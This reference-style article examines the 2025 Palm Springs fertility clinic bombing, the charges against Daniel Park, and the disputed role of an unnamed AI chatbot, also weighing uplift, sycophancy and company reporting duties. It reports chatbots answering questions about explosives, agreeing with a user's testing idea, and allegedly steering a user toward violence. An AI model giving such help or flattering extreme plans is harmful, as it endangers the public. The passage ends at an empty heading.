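# The 2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing and the attacker's reported use of an AI chatbot

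## The attack and the case against Daniel Park

On the morning of 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, about 100 miles from Los Angeles. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) called the attack terrorism. In June, federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Jongyon Park, with supplying chemicals to Bartkus. In presenting the charge, they cited records of Bartkus's research on explosives in an AI chat application that they did not name. Those records are why the bombing comes up in discussions of AI misuse. Park died in custody three weeks after his arrest, before trial.

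### The bombing

The target was American Reproductive Centers, a clinic that offers in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which helps people have children by fertilising eggs in a laboratory. *Man charged in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, from CBS News, notes that the clinic did not perform abortions. According to the police, Bartkus backed a Ford Fusion into a parking space outside the building. The car blew up shortly before 11 a.m. The clinic was closed, and city officials did not believe that any of the four injured people worked there.

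People felt the blast more than a mile away. The clinic's director, Maher Abdallah, said the clinic was "completely obliterated", but the IVF laboratory and the stored embryos were unharmed, according to CBS News' *FBI* (2025), a report from the weekend of the attack. The building also lost power, which could have destroyed the embryos, but it was restored in time. Estimates of the debris field vary. The FBI first gave a radius of 250 feet, while Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, later spoke of debris across 250 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb*. The FBI thought it was probably the largest bombing scene it had handled in Southern California, larger than the scene of a 2018 attack on a day spa in Aliso Viejo.

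Akil Davis, who headed the FBI's Los Angeles field office, called the bombing "an intentional act of terrorism" on the day it happened. The next day he named Bartkus as the suspect and said the FBI had not previously known of him. Detectives believed Bartkus had acted alone at the scene, but they went through his online chats to learn whether anyone had helped him buy parts or refine the design. In Twentynine Palms, sheriff's deputies helped the FBI clear dozens of homes while agents searched Bartkus's home and found explosive material.

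The clinic reopened at another address about two weeks later. In May 2026 it was still months away from returning to its rebuilt premises, as Rosen (2026) reported in *Palm Springs IVF Clinic Owner Reflects on Forgiveness*.

### Antinatalism, pro-mortalism and the alleged motive

Antinatalism is the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. Its best-known academic defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, whose argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If nobody exists, Benatar argues, the absence of pain is still good, even though no one enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because no one misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so starting a life always harms the person who will live it.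 Critics have attacked the asymmetry, especially the idea that an absence can be good when it is good for nobody.

Even if Benatar is right, his conclusion does not support violence, because it concerns only the starting of lives. He distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and he regards death as ordinarily a harm to the person who dies. He would like humanity to die out because people stop having children, and he objects to killing as a means to that end.

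Pro-mortalism, the view that it is better to die sooner than later, is different from antinatalism and makes a stronger claim. A person can accept antinatalism and reject pro-mortalism, as Benatar does. Even pro-mortalism is a claim about what is good for people, and it would need a further premise to justify killing someone who has not agreed to die. That premise would be odd for anyone who objects to birth because nobody consents to being born.

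The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it explains as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best. This explanation conflates separate doctrines, and the last label is easy to misread because "pro-life" normally means opposed to abortion in American politics. Bartkus seems to have meant something wider, an approval of creating life at all, and according to the FBI he regarded IVF as the epitome of it. That would explain why he attacked a clinic that helped people have children.

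The evidence for an ideological motive is fairly direct, since agents drew it from statements they attributed to Bartkus himself, but ideology may not fully explain the attack. The Los Angeles Times found that he had also written of his despondency over the death of a close friend that April. In early June, investigators had still not said why he chose this clinic or whether he meant to die (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*). Davis said that the antinatalist movement had existed for at least ten years and that this was the first violence the FBI had seen come out of it, which counts against the idea that the belief naturally leads to such attacks.

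### What prosecutors alleged against Park

Park was 32 and lived in Kent, a suburb of Seattle. According to court papers, he had posted in an antinatalist forum on Reddit for nearly a decade, and in 2016 he wrote there about recruiting others. In March 2025 he looked for antinatalists in Washington state to join him in protests or other gatherings, but got no public reply. Relatives told investigators that he had made pro-mortalist remarks since high school.

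How Park came to know Bartkus is a little unclear. Ding and colleagues reported Davis as saying that the two met in online antinatalist forums and bonded over a shared belief that people should not exist. CBS News reported the same day that Davis said the FBI had not confirmed how they met. Agents may have been confident that the two met in such forums but not yet found their first exchange. By 2025 the men also knew each other in person. Relatives of both said the two had been visiting each other for at least a year.

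The case centred on ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can also be made into an explosive. According to the complaint, Park bought it online in several transactions between October 2022 and May 2025. The first purchase came more than two years before the AI chat records that prosecutors cited, which date from January 2025, though it does not show that he had a bombing in mind in 2022.

Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate to Bartkus that month and shortly afterwards travelled to Twentynine Palms, where he stayed from 25 January to 8 February. The chat records date from three days before he arrived. The two men spent time in Bartkus's room and in a detached garage, where his relatives said they were "running experiments". The family did not report any concern to the authorities. When agents searched the garage after the bombing, they found laboratory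 equipment and large quantities of chemicals of the kind used in homemade bombs.

Days before the attack, Park allegedly paid for another 90 pounds of ammonium nitrate, which went to Bartkus. Agents who searched Park's home in Kent found more chemicals and handwritten notes about explosives. Davis said one note resembled the explosive recipe used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

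The FBI acknowledged a gap in the evidence in the complaint. Analysis of the blast site showed that ammonium nitrate could have been part of the explosive, but Ding and colleagues reported that investigators could not establish this conclusively. If prosecutors' account of the shipments was right, Park sent a precursor to a man who then built a bomb, but they could not show that the precursor went into it. It is also uncertain whether anything Bartkus may have learned about ammonium nitrate, from whatever source, contributed to the bomb.

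Park flew to Europe on 21 May, four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May at the request of the United States. FBI agents arrested him on the night of 3 June at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York, where he agreed to an interview. On 4 June he appeared in Brooklyn before federal judge Cheryl Pollak, who ordered him detained, saying he posed a serious risk. He arrived at a federal jail in Los Angeles on 13 June.

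### The complaint and the charge

A criminal complaint opens many federal cases. It sets out the offence and the main facts, and it rests on an affidavit, a sworn written statement by an investigator, in this case FBI special agent Andrew Bland. A judge who approves a complaint decides only that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the offence, and ordinarily does so before the defence can respond. The Justice Department's announcement included the usual reminder that a complaint is "merely an allegation" and that the defendant is presumed innocent.

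Prosecutors normally also need an indictment to take a serious federal charge to trial. An indictment is a formal charge from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private. In an earlier terrorism case in the same federal district, FBI agents arrested Mark Domingo on a complaint over a plan to bomb a rally in Long Beach, and a grand jury later indicted him. The Justice Department announced the indictment in *Federal Grand Jury Charges San Fernando Valley Man*.

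The complaint accused Park of providing, and attempting to provide, material support to terrorists, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Federal law defines material support broadly, and includes money, goods, training, lodging, expert advice and explosives. The recipient need not belong to any organisation, so helping one man who is planning one attack can qualify. But the helper has to know or intend that the help will go towards a terrorist crime, and this would probably have been the hard part to prove at a trial. Parcels and payments tend to leave records, but what Park understood the chemicals to be for had to be inferred from the beliefs he shared with Bartkus, the fortnight in Twentynine Palms, the second payment so close to the attack and the departure for Europe. The inference is strong if each of those facts holds up.

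Some of the press coverage got details of the case wrong. The alleged total was 270 pounds of an explosive precursor. The figure of 180 pounds, which often appears by itself, covers only the January shipments. Korea Daily's headline, *Korean American Charged in Palm Springs Bombing, Supplied 270 Pounds of Explosives*, incorrectly describes the precursor as explosives.

Several outlets, as well as Ding and colleagues, also wrote that Poland extradited Park, but the Justice Department said he was "ordered deported". A state extradites a suspect by surrendering him to another state for prosecution, usually under a treaty, and deports a foreigner by removing him from its own territory. The practical result for Park was the same. CBS News reported that four Polish border guards accompanied him on his return, which fits a deportation.

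The third mistake is that Korea Daily called the document prosecutors made public on 4 June an indictment, when it was a complaint. The detailed public allegations come from a complaint, but a grand jury may have indicted Park later. According to Reuters' *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* (2025), the federal Bureau of Prisons said after Park's death that he had been awaiting trial following an indictment for malicious destruction of property, which is a different offence from material support. An Associated Press report of the death, which Newsday (2025) carried, gave the charge as material support and mentioned no indictment.

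### Park's death

On the morning of 24 June 2025, staff at the Metropolitan Detention Center in Los Angeles found Park unresponsive. Doctors at a hospital pronounced him dead that day. Two days later, the Los Angeles County medical examiner announced that it had ruled his death a suicide, Reuters reported. The final autopsy report was still pending.

Park's death ended the prosecution, and the only other person investigators had linked to the bomb was already dead. Judge Pollak's order had addressed the risk of releasing Park and left his guilt to be decided at trial. No jury heard the evidence, and no defence lawyer cross-examined Bland before a jury about the shipments or the garage, or offered another explanation for two and a half years of purchases. The account of Bartkus's use of the AI chat application comes from the same affidavit, so it too is an investigator's sworn allegation that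 nobody could contest at trial.

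## What the authorities said about the chatbot

The Justice Department's public account of the chatbot is one sentence in its announcement of Park's arrest. The department said records from "an AI chat application" showed that, three days before Park arrived at his house, Bartkus had researched how to make "powerful explosions" with ammonium nitrate. Park arrived on 25 January 2025, so the research dates from about 22 January, nearly four months before the bombing.

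The word "researched" does not mean that Bartkus learned anything new. Prosecutors did not write that the application had given him a design, that he had followed its answers, or that he had told it anything about a clinic.

The department issued the announcement in two versions, one from Washington and one from the US Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, and the sentence is the same in both. The Justice Department last updated the Los Angeles page in November 2025, more than four months after Park's death, and the sentence is still there, unchanged. Both versions quote the attorney general, the FBI director and Essayli, and the Los Angeles version also quotes Davis. In their quotes, the officials discuss the attack, the chemicals and Park, but none of them mentions AI.

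Davis was still asking the public for information that day. He said investigators had to learn "what exactly caused the explosion", among other things. The statement about the chatbot therefore dates from early in the investigation, when the FBI probably could not have matched anything in the conversation to the finished bomb.

### One user or two

Press accounts of the same complaint disagree about who used the chatbot. Ding and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, named only Bartkus. They cited the complaint for several technical topics he had raised with the application. The press release omits those topics, so the reporters seem to have worked from more than the release. Doug Kari, a freelance journalist writing for the Long Beach Post, also named only Bartkus, but he was quoting the release (with "explosives" mistakenly in place of "explosions"), so his article is not independent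 support. The Los Angeles Times cited the complaint when describing the same research by Bartkus but did not mention AI.

The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) twice describes both men as using a chatbot. Near the top, it cites prosecutors as saying that Park and Bartkus plotted for more than a year and consulted a chatbot "that helped them devise recipes for explosives". Further down, it reports that investigators had determined that the two men asked a chatbot about a common explosive.

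The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms connected with AI, also lists both men as users in *Incident 1104*. Its editors compiled the entry from three published items, including the Times article, so it isn't independent confirmation of the Times' version. Researchers who cite the database for the claim that Park used the chatbot may only be citing the Times indirectly.

Bland's affidavit would show which wording is correct, but the Justice Department's releases only summarise it and the newspapers quote only fragments, which are not enough to tell. The Times's version cannot be dismissed, because the paper printed a line from one of the chatbot's replies that is not in the press release. Its reporter therefore had either the affidavit or a good account of it. The Times also covered the hearing in Brooklyn, where a prosecutor spoke, and "according to prosecutors" could refer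 to something said there or elsewhere that day.

Both versions could be true. The Times said the reply came from "one exchange", which suggests there were others. Bartkus might have used the application alone on 22 January and again with Park during the two weeks in Twentynine Palms, but none of the accounts reports a second session.

A more mundane explanation is that the Times compressed several facts into one sentence. Agents found "multiple recipes for explosives" at Bartkus's home, according to the same article, and the two men experimented together. A reporter on deadline could easily have merged the recipes, the experiments and the chatbot into a single joint activity. The phrase about plotting for more than a year hints at this, because the men's relatives had spoken only of visits going back that far.

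The account in which only Bartkus used the chatbot has better support. Prosecutors were charging Park, and what he knew was probably the hardest thing to prove. A record of him asking a chatbot about explosives would have been excellent evidence of that, yet their announcement of his arrest attributed the research to Bartkus alone. They may have been withholding such a record for trial, though that would have been odd.

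Even if both men used the chatbot, the claim that it helped them devise recipes would need separate evidence. The statement that Bartkus researched explosions describes only what he asked, while the claim that the chatbot helped him devise a recipe implies that its answers contributed to what he wrote down or made. Prosecutors may have believed this, but they did not say so in either release, and the Times did not quote them saying it.

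### The one published reply

The Times printed one sentence of the chatbot's output. In it, the chatbot gave no instructions but agreed that further testing of the kind under discussion could, in theory, be informative.

The reply shows that the application did not refuse at that point in the conversation. It also referred to the explosive by name, so the application had identified the subject correctly. Because the chatbot was agreeing with something, the idea of further testing probably came from the user. The user may have arrived with some knowledge and wanted a second opinion, but could equally have been repeating an idea from one of the chatbot's earlier answers.

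Readers can infer very little about the rest of the conversation from one sentence. The chatbot may have refused several earlier questions or answered all of them. The user may have presented the subject as mining, chemistry coursework or fiction. The next reply may have contained detailed guidance or a warning.

The line also reached the public only after an agent and a newspaper editor had each selected it, for different reasons. An agent who writes an affidavit picks out what supports the charge. In *USA v. Rinderknecht* (2025), a case from the same federal district about the Palisades Fire, the agent stated that the affidavit was meant only to show probable cause and gave conversations "in substance and in part only". Such wording is routine, and if Bland worked the same way, the affidavit in this case would contain the passages that looked worst for the suspects and would not have to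 include a refusal. A newspaper editor would avoid printing anything a reader could use to build a bomb. The line's mildness and its presence in a terrorism case are therefore both weak evidence of how dangerous the other replies were.

A trial can reveal more of a conversation with a chatbot. When Jonathan Rinderknecht, the defendant in the Palisades Fire case, went on trial in 2026, jurors also heard about ChatGPT's side of the exchanges. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026), they learned that he had repeatedly asked for images of a burning city and had cursed at the chatbot when it objected that the scenes were too violent. Requests for pictures are very different from questions about explosives, but such objections matter a great deal in judging a chatbot's conduct, and it is not known whether the chatbot Park used made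 any.

### What remains undisclosed

Prosecutors did not name the product or its maker. Many chat applications run on another company's model, so knowing the product's name would not necessarily identify the model's developer. The omission is probably not significant in itself, because federal prosecutors often describe uncharged companies in generic terms and had no reason to accuse this one of anything.

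Las Vegas police were more forthcoming after a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel there in January 2025. Within a week, they named ChatGPT as the chatbot he had used and described some of his queries (Fortune, 2025). Nothing in the official statements about the Palm Springs bombing supports or rules out the possibility that Bartkus also used ChatGPT.

It is also unclear how the FBI obtained the records. Agents searched a cellphone that Bartkus had set up to film the bombing, and they could have found the conversation on that phone or on another of his devices. They could also have obtained it from the company through a legal demand, in which case the company would know that investigators were interested in one of its users. Otherwise, the company might have heard about the case from the news, with no way to tell that the unnamed product was its own.

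The full logs are not public, and the word "researched" could describe anything from a single curious question to a month of persistent work. The logs would show any refusals or warnings, how long Bartkus spent on the subject, whether he returned to it after January, and whether he pressed for details or gave up after a few loose questions. They might also show whether he typed anything that revealed an intention to hurt people, which would help establish whether the company could have noticed him.

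The chat logs alone would not show whether the chatbot's answers were accurate or whether they matched what Bartkus built. Chatbots can give wrong answers about chemistry with complete confidence, so an expert would have to check the answers, and officials have published no such assessment. Comparing the answers with the bomb would be hard while it remains uncertain whether the bomb contained ammonium nitrate.

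No AI company is known to have confirmed or denied that its product was involved. The AI Incident Database labels its entry "Responded", but the item tagged as a response is the Times' article rather than a company statement. The entry doesn't name the chatbot and lists its developer only as "large language model developers".

A company can confirm a connection to a crime without accepting blame, as OpenAI did after the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), spokesperson Kate Waters said that the company had identified a ChatGPT account it believed was associated with the suspect, and that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". OpenAI was under some pressure to speak because Florida's attorney general had just announced a criminal investigation and sent the company subpoenas. In the Palm Springs case, the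 product has not been named, so reporters and officials have no particular company to press, and every company can stay silent with little consequence.

### Why the records are in the complaint

Prosecutors said little about the chatbot, but they brought it up because the charge required them to connect Park's shipments of a common fertiliser to a terrorist purpose. A record of Bartkus looking into explosions made with that fertiliser, in the same month as the first shipments, helps make the connection.

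The press release mentions the chatbot between the January shipments and the "experiments" in the garage. This order suggests that the experiments involved explosives and that Park, who was there for them, knew what the chemicals were for. The inference is reasonable, but a defence lawyer would have objected that Park had not yet arrived when Bartkus used the chatbot, and that Bartkus's questions do not show what Park knew.

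Prosecutors used the chatbot records as evidence of what Bartkus intended, and his questions would have shown that even if the chatbot had refused every one. A search history or a library loan record could have served the same purpose in the complaint. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the chatbot's answers were correct or that Bartkus would have failed without them, and they had little reason to address either point in an affidavit.

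*Suspected Accomplice of Palm Springs Bomber Dies After Being Found Unresponsive* (McLaughlin, 2025) and Reuters both reported that the charge against Park was malicious destruction of property. A jury considering that charge would have had to decide what part Park played in wrecking the building, but not how much Bartkus learned from a chatbot. Even a completed trial on this charge, too, might have left that question unanswered.

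## How officials, journalists and analysts judged the chatbot's role

There has been no trial and no chat logs have been published, so judgments about the chatbot's role have come from reporters, police officers and terrorism researchers. Few have written about Palm Springs at length. Most were discussing attackers' use of AI in general, and their main arguments had already been made publicly in January 2025, after an explosion in Las Vegas.

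### The Las Vegas precedent

The soldier in the Las Vegas Cybertruck case was Matthew Livelsberger, of the US Army Special Forces. On New Year's Day 2025 he killed himself in the rented vehicle as the fuel and fireworks inside exploded, injuring seven bystanders. When the police identified him, an investigator at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, checked whether he had used it and found questions about explosives from five days before the explosion. That account comes from *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in 2026. OpenAI gave the logs to the police, who made some of the queries public.

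Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer". He said this was the first case he knew of on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

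A local reporter then put the same 22 queries to ChatGPT and got detailed answers to 21 of them in under eight minutes. The experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about how much this mattered. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the answers that Livelsberger could not have found elsewhere. He would have worried if the chatbot had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought a model should plainly refuse to give such answers, and that the failure was bad in itself because OpenAI's own policy was to prevent it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought anxiety about ChatGPT distracted people from asking why Livelsberger had done it.

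Maynard and Pierson can both be right, because a chatbot's answer may contain nothing that a library doesn't and still be one the developer had promised not to give. Much of the later argument about AI and terrorism conflates these two complaints.

The police had also published queries that the experts, or anyone else, could try again. Nobody can do that for Palm Springs, where the public has seen only one sentence of the chatbot's output, so commentators who judge that chatbot's role are mostly reasoning from other cases.

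### The argument that the chatbot helped

On the day prosecutors announced the charge against Park, CNBC went further than they had. The headline of its *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) ends "to help plan attack", and the opening sentence attributes the claim to federal authorities. In its announcement, the Justice Department said only that Bartkus had researched explosions. CNBC also wrote that both men used the program, as the New York Times did. This supports the Times' version only slightly, since both outlets were reporting the same day's court papers and statements and could have made the same mistake.

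The headline may still be accurate in a weak sense, since someone who looks things up while preparing an attack is using the tool to help plan it, whether or not the answers are any good. Readers are likely to take it to mean that the chatbot made a difference, and later accounts have moved toward that reading. *The Radicalization Pipeline We Are Not Talking About*, a blog post by the consultancy Redlands Strategies, names Palm Springs and refers to "extensive chatbot use during the preparation phase", but officials have never said how much Bartkus used the application. In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classification of the Palm Springs entry lists AI as the main cause of the risk and the intent as "unintentional". The second label does not suit a car bombing, and any count of incidents based on these labels will get this one wrong.

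A better argument for the chatbot's importance is that a user can have a conversation with it. A search engine returns pages written for other readers, so the user has to know the right terms, decide which page applies to his situation and notice when he has misunderstood it. With a chatbot, he can describe what he has, ask a follow-up question and come back when something goes wrong. For a beginner, knowing what to ask next may be harder than finding the information.

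*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), which draws on a database of that year's plots and attacks, found that plotters used AI to learn, visualise an attack and refine their tactics through "conversational, personalized guidance". Small Wars Journal, a website on military affairs, reprinted the introduction, which discusses the year's cases as a group and does not mention Palm Springs. The introduction supports the general claim that attackers find such guidance useful, but does not establish whether Bartkus received any.

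Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, compared chatbots with the "virtual planners" of earlier years when he spoke to the German broadcaster DW about lone attackers in general. These were people in conflict zones who coached attackers from a distance. The comparison holds for advice, since both can answer questions as a plan develops. But human planners wanted the attack to happen and would follow up with a recruit who lost heart, whereas a general-purpose chatbot normally doesn't contact a user who stops writing to it.

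A chatbot might still encourage a user simply by agreeing with him. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) discusses Palm Springs, Las Vegas and several other cases, and argues that analysts should think of a chatbot as an environment as well as an instrument. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can make the chatbots sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they already believe. Family and friends tend to challenge an extreme idea. If a chatbot doesn't, Varga argues, each unchallenged statement becomes the starting point for the next, and the user comes to experience the resulting beliefs as entirely his own.

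In the one published reply, the chatbot agreed that more testing could be informative. Campbell's *What we know about the man*, a CNN report from two days after the bombing, quotes Bartkus's father as calling his son "a follower" who would probably go along with something if somebody said it was a good idea. Such a person might well be susceptible to an agreeable chatbot.

The details are weak evidence, though. Bartkus's father had not seen him for ten years, and the description fits the influence of a friend at least as well as that of a chatbot. According to the relatives, Bartkus's friendship with Park began before the chat records that prosecutors cited. Varga writes only that Bartkus used a chatbot for technical research. His main example of a chatbot as an environment is a 2026 school shooting in Canada, and he accepts that the evidence "does not prove a single causal pathway".

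Some writers go further and claim that a chatbot can start radicalisation. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, from June 2026, bases this claim on a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas. They allege that Google's Gemini convinced him that he was at the centre of a conspiracy and sent him to attack a truck at Miami's airport. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google described the conversations as part of a lengthy role-play. Even if every allegation is true, the case is a poor guide to the Palm Springs bombing, because Bartkus had a human ally and held beliefs that other people had been discussing online for years.

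By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI was, in the words of its founder, Adam Hadley, "an operational assistant in a real plot or attack". Hadley said the cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths (quoted in WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel*, 2026). These totals concern attacks in general, and they show that the practice is no longer rare or merely hypothetical. But a death is "linked" to AI in such a count if the attacker consulted a chatbot, even if he ignored the answer.

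### The argument that it added little

David Wells, a former head of research at the United Nations' counterterrorism directorate, found no public case in which AI had clearly given an attacker a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. He published this finding in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* in September 2025, four months after the bombing. The cases he lists include Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and the arrest of a man in New York who said he had used AI to make a device that he threw onto subway tracks. He does not list Palm Springs, so his conclusion is not a judgment of that case. Including it would probably not have changed his conclusion, because the public record contains no answer from the chatbot that would have given the attacker a capability that was hard to get elsewhere.

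Wells also gives a good reason to distrust rising counts of attacks involving chatbots. Many people, including attackers, now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, so investigators will find chatbots in more and more cases even if the tools make nobody more dangerous. Analysts need to distinguish attackers whom a chatbot helped from those who merely had the same habits as everyone else, and a count of cases does not show the difference. Wells advises officials not to overreact to isolated examples.

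The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view in 2026. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, covers terrorism in general and does not mention Palm Springs. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that much of the information an attacker might want is already online, and that AI mainly organises it faster and tailors it to the user. Many attacks fail for reasons such as stress, inexperience or bad logistics that a chatbot's advice cannot fix. They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and no great rise in sophisticated attacks.

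This description of what a chatbot could have done for Bartkus seems plausible, because he needed chemicals, a place to work and time to experiment, which a chatbot could not supply.

Saving time can still matter. Experts can usually finish a project without help, but an amateur who gets stuck may give up, so a tool that saves him several weeks of confusion could determine whether he finishes. Maynard said Livelsberger could have found the same things elsewhere, but that doesn't show he would have kept looking. CSIS partly concedes this, noting that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious risk.

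Some of the best evidence against the sceptics comes from north-east Nigeria. For *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. They told her that both of its main factions had set up units to consult AI tools and pass advice to commanders, that foreign operatives had trained selected members, and that AI had helped with weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* contrasts this with the prevailing view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda. Wells had argued something close to that view.

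Juelich did not measure how much the tools improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that they enabled attacks the group could not otherwise have carried out. The former fighters she interviewed described more effective weapons and better-coordinated attacks, but they may credit AI with improvements that came from practice or from the outsiders who trained them. Sources also disagree about when the interviews took place, which makes it hard to tell which generation of chatbots the fighters meant. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Chatbots improved a great deal over that period, and Bartkus's recorded research dates from January 2025.

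Juelich's findings are substantial evidence against the claim that terrorists gain little from AI, but they are hard to apply to Palm Springs. On the public evidence, Bartkus had only a chat application and a friend, whereas Boko Haram had paid accounts, trainers and staff whose job was to get useful answers.

### The argument about a missed warning

Even if the sceptics are right that Bartkus could have found the same information elsewhere in an afternoon, his questions to the chatbot about explosions left a record nearly four months before the bombing. Some analysts consider that record more important than the quality of the answers. Varga, who includes Palm Springs among his examples, writes that in nearly every case he examined, counterterrorism officials had no way of seeing the attacker's use of AI. He wants companies to look for patterns that build up over weeks, such as growing fixation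 or research into methods, and to have formal arrangements for referring users to the police. Varga has developed a platform that monitors conversations with chatbots, so he has some expertise in the remedy he proposes and also an interest in it.

The debate became urgent in February 2026, when Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account the previous June over exchanges about gun violence. The company considered telling the police, decided there was no imminent and credible plan, and banned the account. Lawsuits allege that several employees had recommended contacting Canadian authorities and that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has since said that under its new referral rules it would report the first account to the police.

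American privacy law generally prevents technology companies from handing over users' conversations without a judge's permission, with exceptions that include emergencies threatening death or serious injury. The Star set out the dispute over whether companies should have to do more, in an article that discusses Las Vegas and the Canadian shooting but not Palm Springs. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make companies report suspicious activity, much as banks must report suspicious payments. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. He argues that a conversation gives them more context than a search query does, and that companies have a motive to keep quiet about exchanges that make their products look bad.

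Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, agrees that a company has an ethical obligation to act on a threat it knows about, but he opposes a legal requirement because it could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that a flood of reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that is not timely, relevant and actionable. Even Marple accepts that false alarms are a problem, since novelists, fantasists and researchers testing the chatbot can all have alarming conversations with it.

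The objectors' case is stronger than it may seem. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged just one in every 100,000 of them each week would produce 8,000 false alarms a week, and someone would have to look into each one. CSIS likewise argues that terrorism is so rare that a high score from a predictive counterterrorism system does not mean a person will commit violence, and that such systems put innocent people under suspicion.

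Whether a duty to warn would have stopped Bartkus depends on what he typed. If he told the chatbot that he meant to hurt people, a report in January could have given the FBI months to act. If he only asked about ammonium nitrate, his questions would probably not have met any threshold that requires an imminent and credible plan. McMahill doubted that even Livelsberger's questions could have raised an alarm beforehand. OpenAI set up its internal channel for reporting concerns about users only after the Las Vegas explosion, and it is unknown whether the company behind Bartkus's application had anything similar in January 2025.

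Two days after the bombing, and more than two weeks before prosecutors mentioned a chatbot, Palm Springs police chief Andy Mills criticized people for not reporting Bartkus. He told CNN that people in chat rooms and others connected to Bartkus "had to have known, in my opinion" that he was up to something. Campbell reported that Bartkus had also posted on YouTube about his experiments with explosive materials, which Mills said "should have been reported".

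His remark is hard to reconcile with Varga's description of a threat that nobody outside the conversation could see. The chats were private, but Bartkus had shown some of his experiments publicly, and his relatives knew that he and Park were experimenting in the garage. Viewers and relatives arguably had more evidence of a threat than a company with only a few questions about fertiliser. Mills was speaking with hindsight, and people in online groups see a lot of talk that comes to nothing. Still, Bartkus's posts were on YouTube, which had long experience of moderating dangerous material, and the FBI had not heard of him before the bombing.

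## Did the chatbot add anything beyond ordinary search?

Bartkus's YouTube videos were a missed warning, and they are also evidence of what he could do before he asked a chatbot about explosives. Nobody can judge what the chatbot added without some idea of his earlier ability.

### Uplift, the search baseline and but-for causation

Uplift is how much a tool increases a person's ability to do harm. A chatbot's uplift is usually measured against the search baseline, meaning what the same person could have learned from a search engine, forums or books. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, defines uplift similarly but explicitly includes speed and reliability. On this definition, an answer counts if it gets someone to a result sooner or with fewer failures, but a wrong answer doesn't count, however confident it sounds.

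But-for causation is a different test from uplift. A factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Uplift comes in degrees, whereas a factor either is a but-for cause or isn't. A chatbot can meet either test without meeting the other. If it saves a capable bomb-maker a weekend, it gives him uplift, but it isn't a but-for cause of a bombing he would have carried out anyway. If it tells a man only what he could have found on the first page of search results, the information gives him no uplift, but the chatbot may still be a but-for cause if he would never have bothered to search. Showing that the information was already online therefore establishes that he could have learned it without the chatbot, but not that he would have carried out the bombing anyway.

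The but-for test also gives odd results when a person has two sources for the same fact, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Bartkus heard a fact from the chatbot and, a few days later, from Park. Either source alone would have been enough for him to know it, so neither is a but-for cause of his knowing it.

The answer can also depend on how one describes the harm. If the harm is a bombing at the clinic, the chatbot mattered only if it made the attack possible. If the harm is this particular explosion, which injured four people and damaged buildings several blocks away, advice that made the blast larger might be enough. Ding and colleagues reported that the January discussion centred on how to create the most powerful blast, so this is a real possibility.

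### What the men already knew

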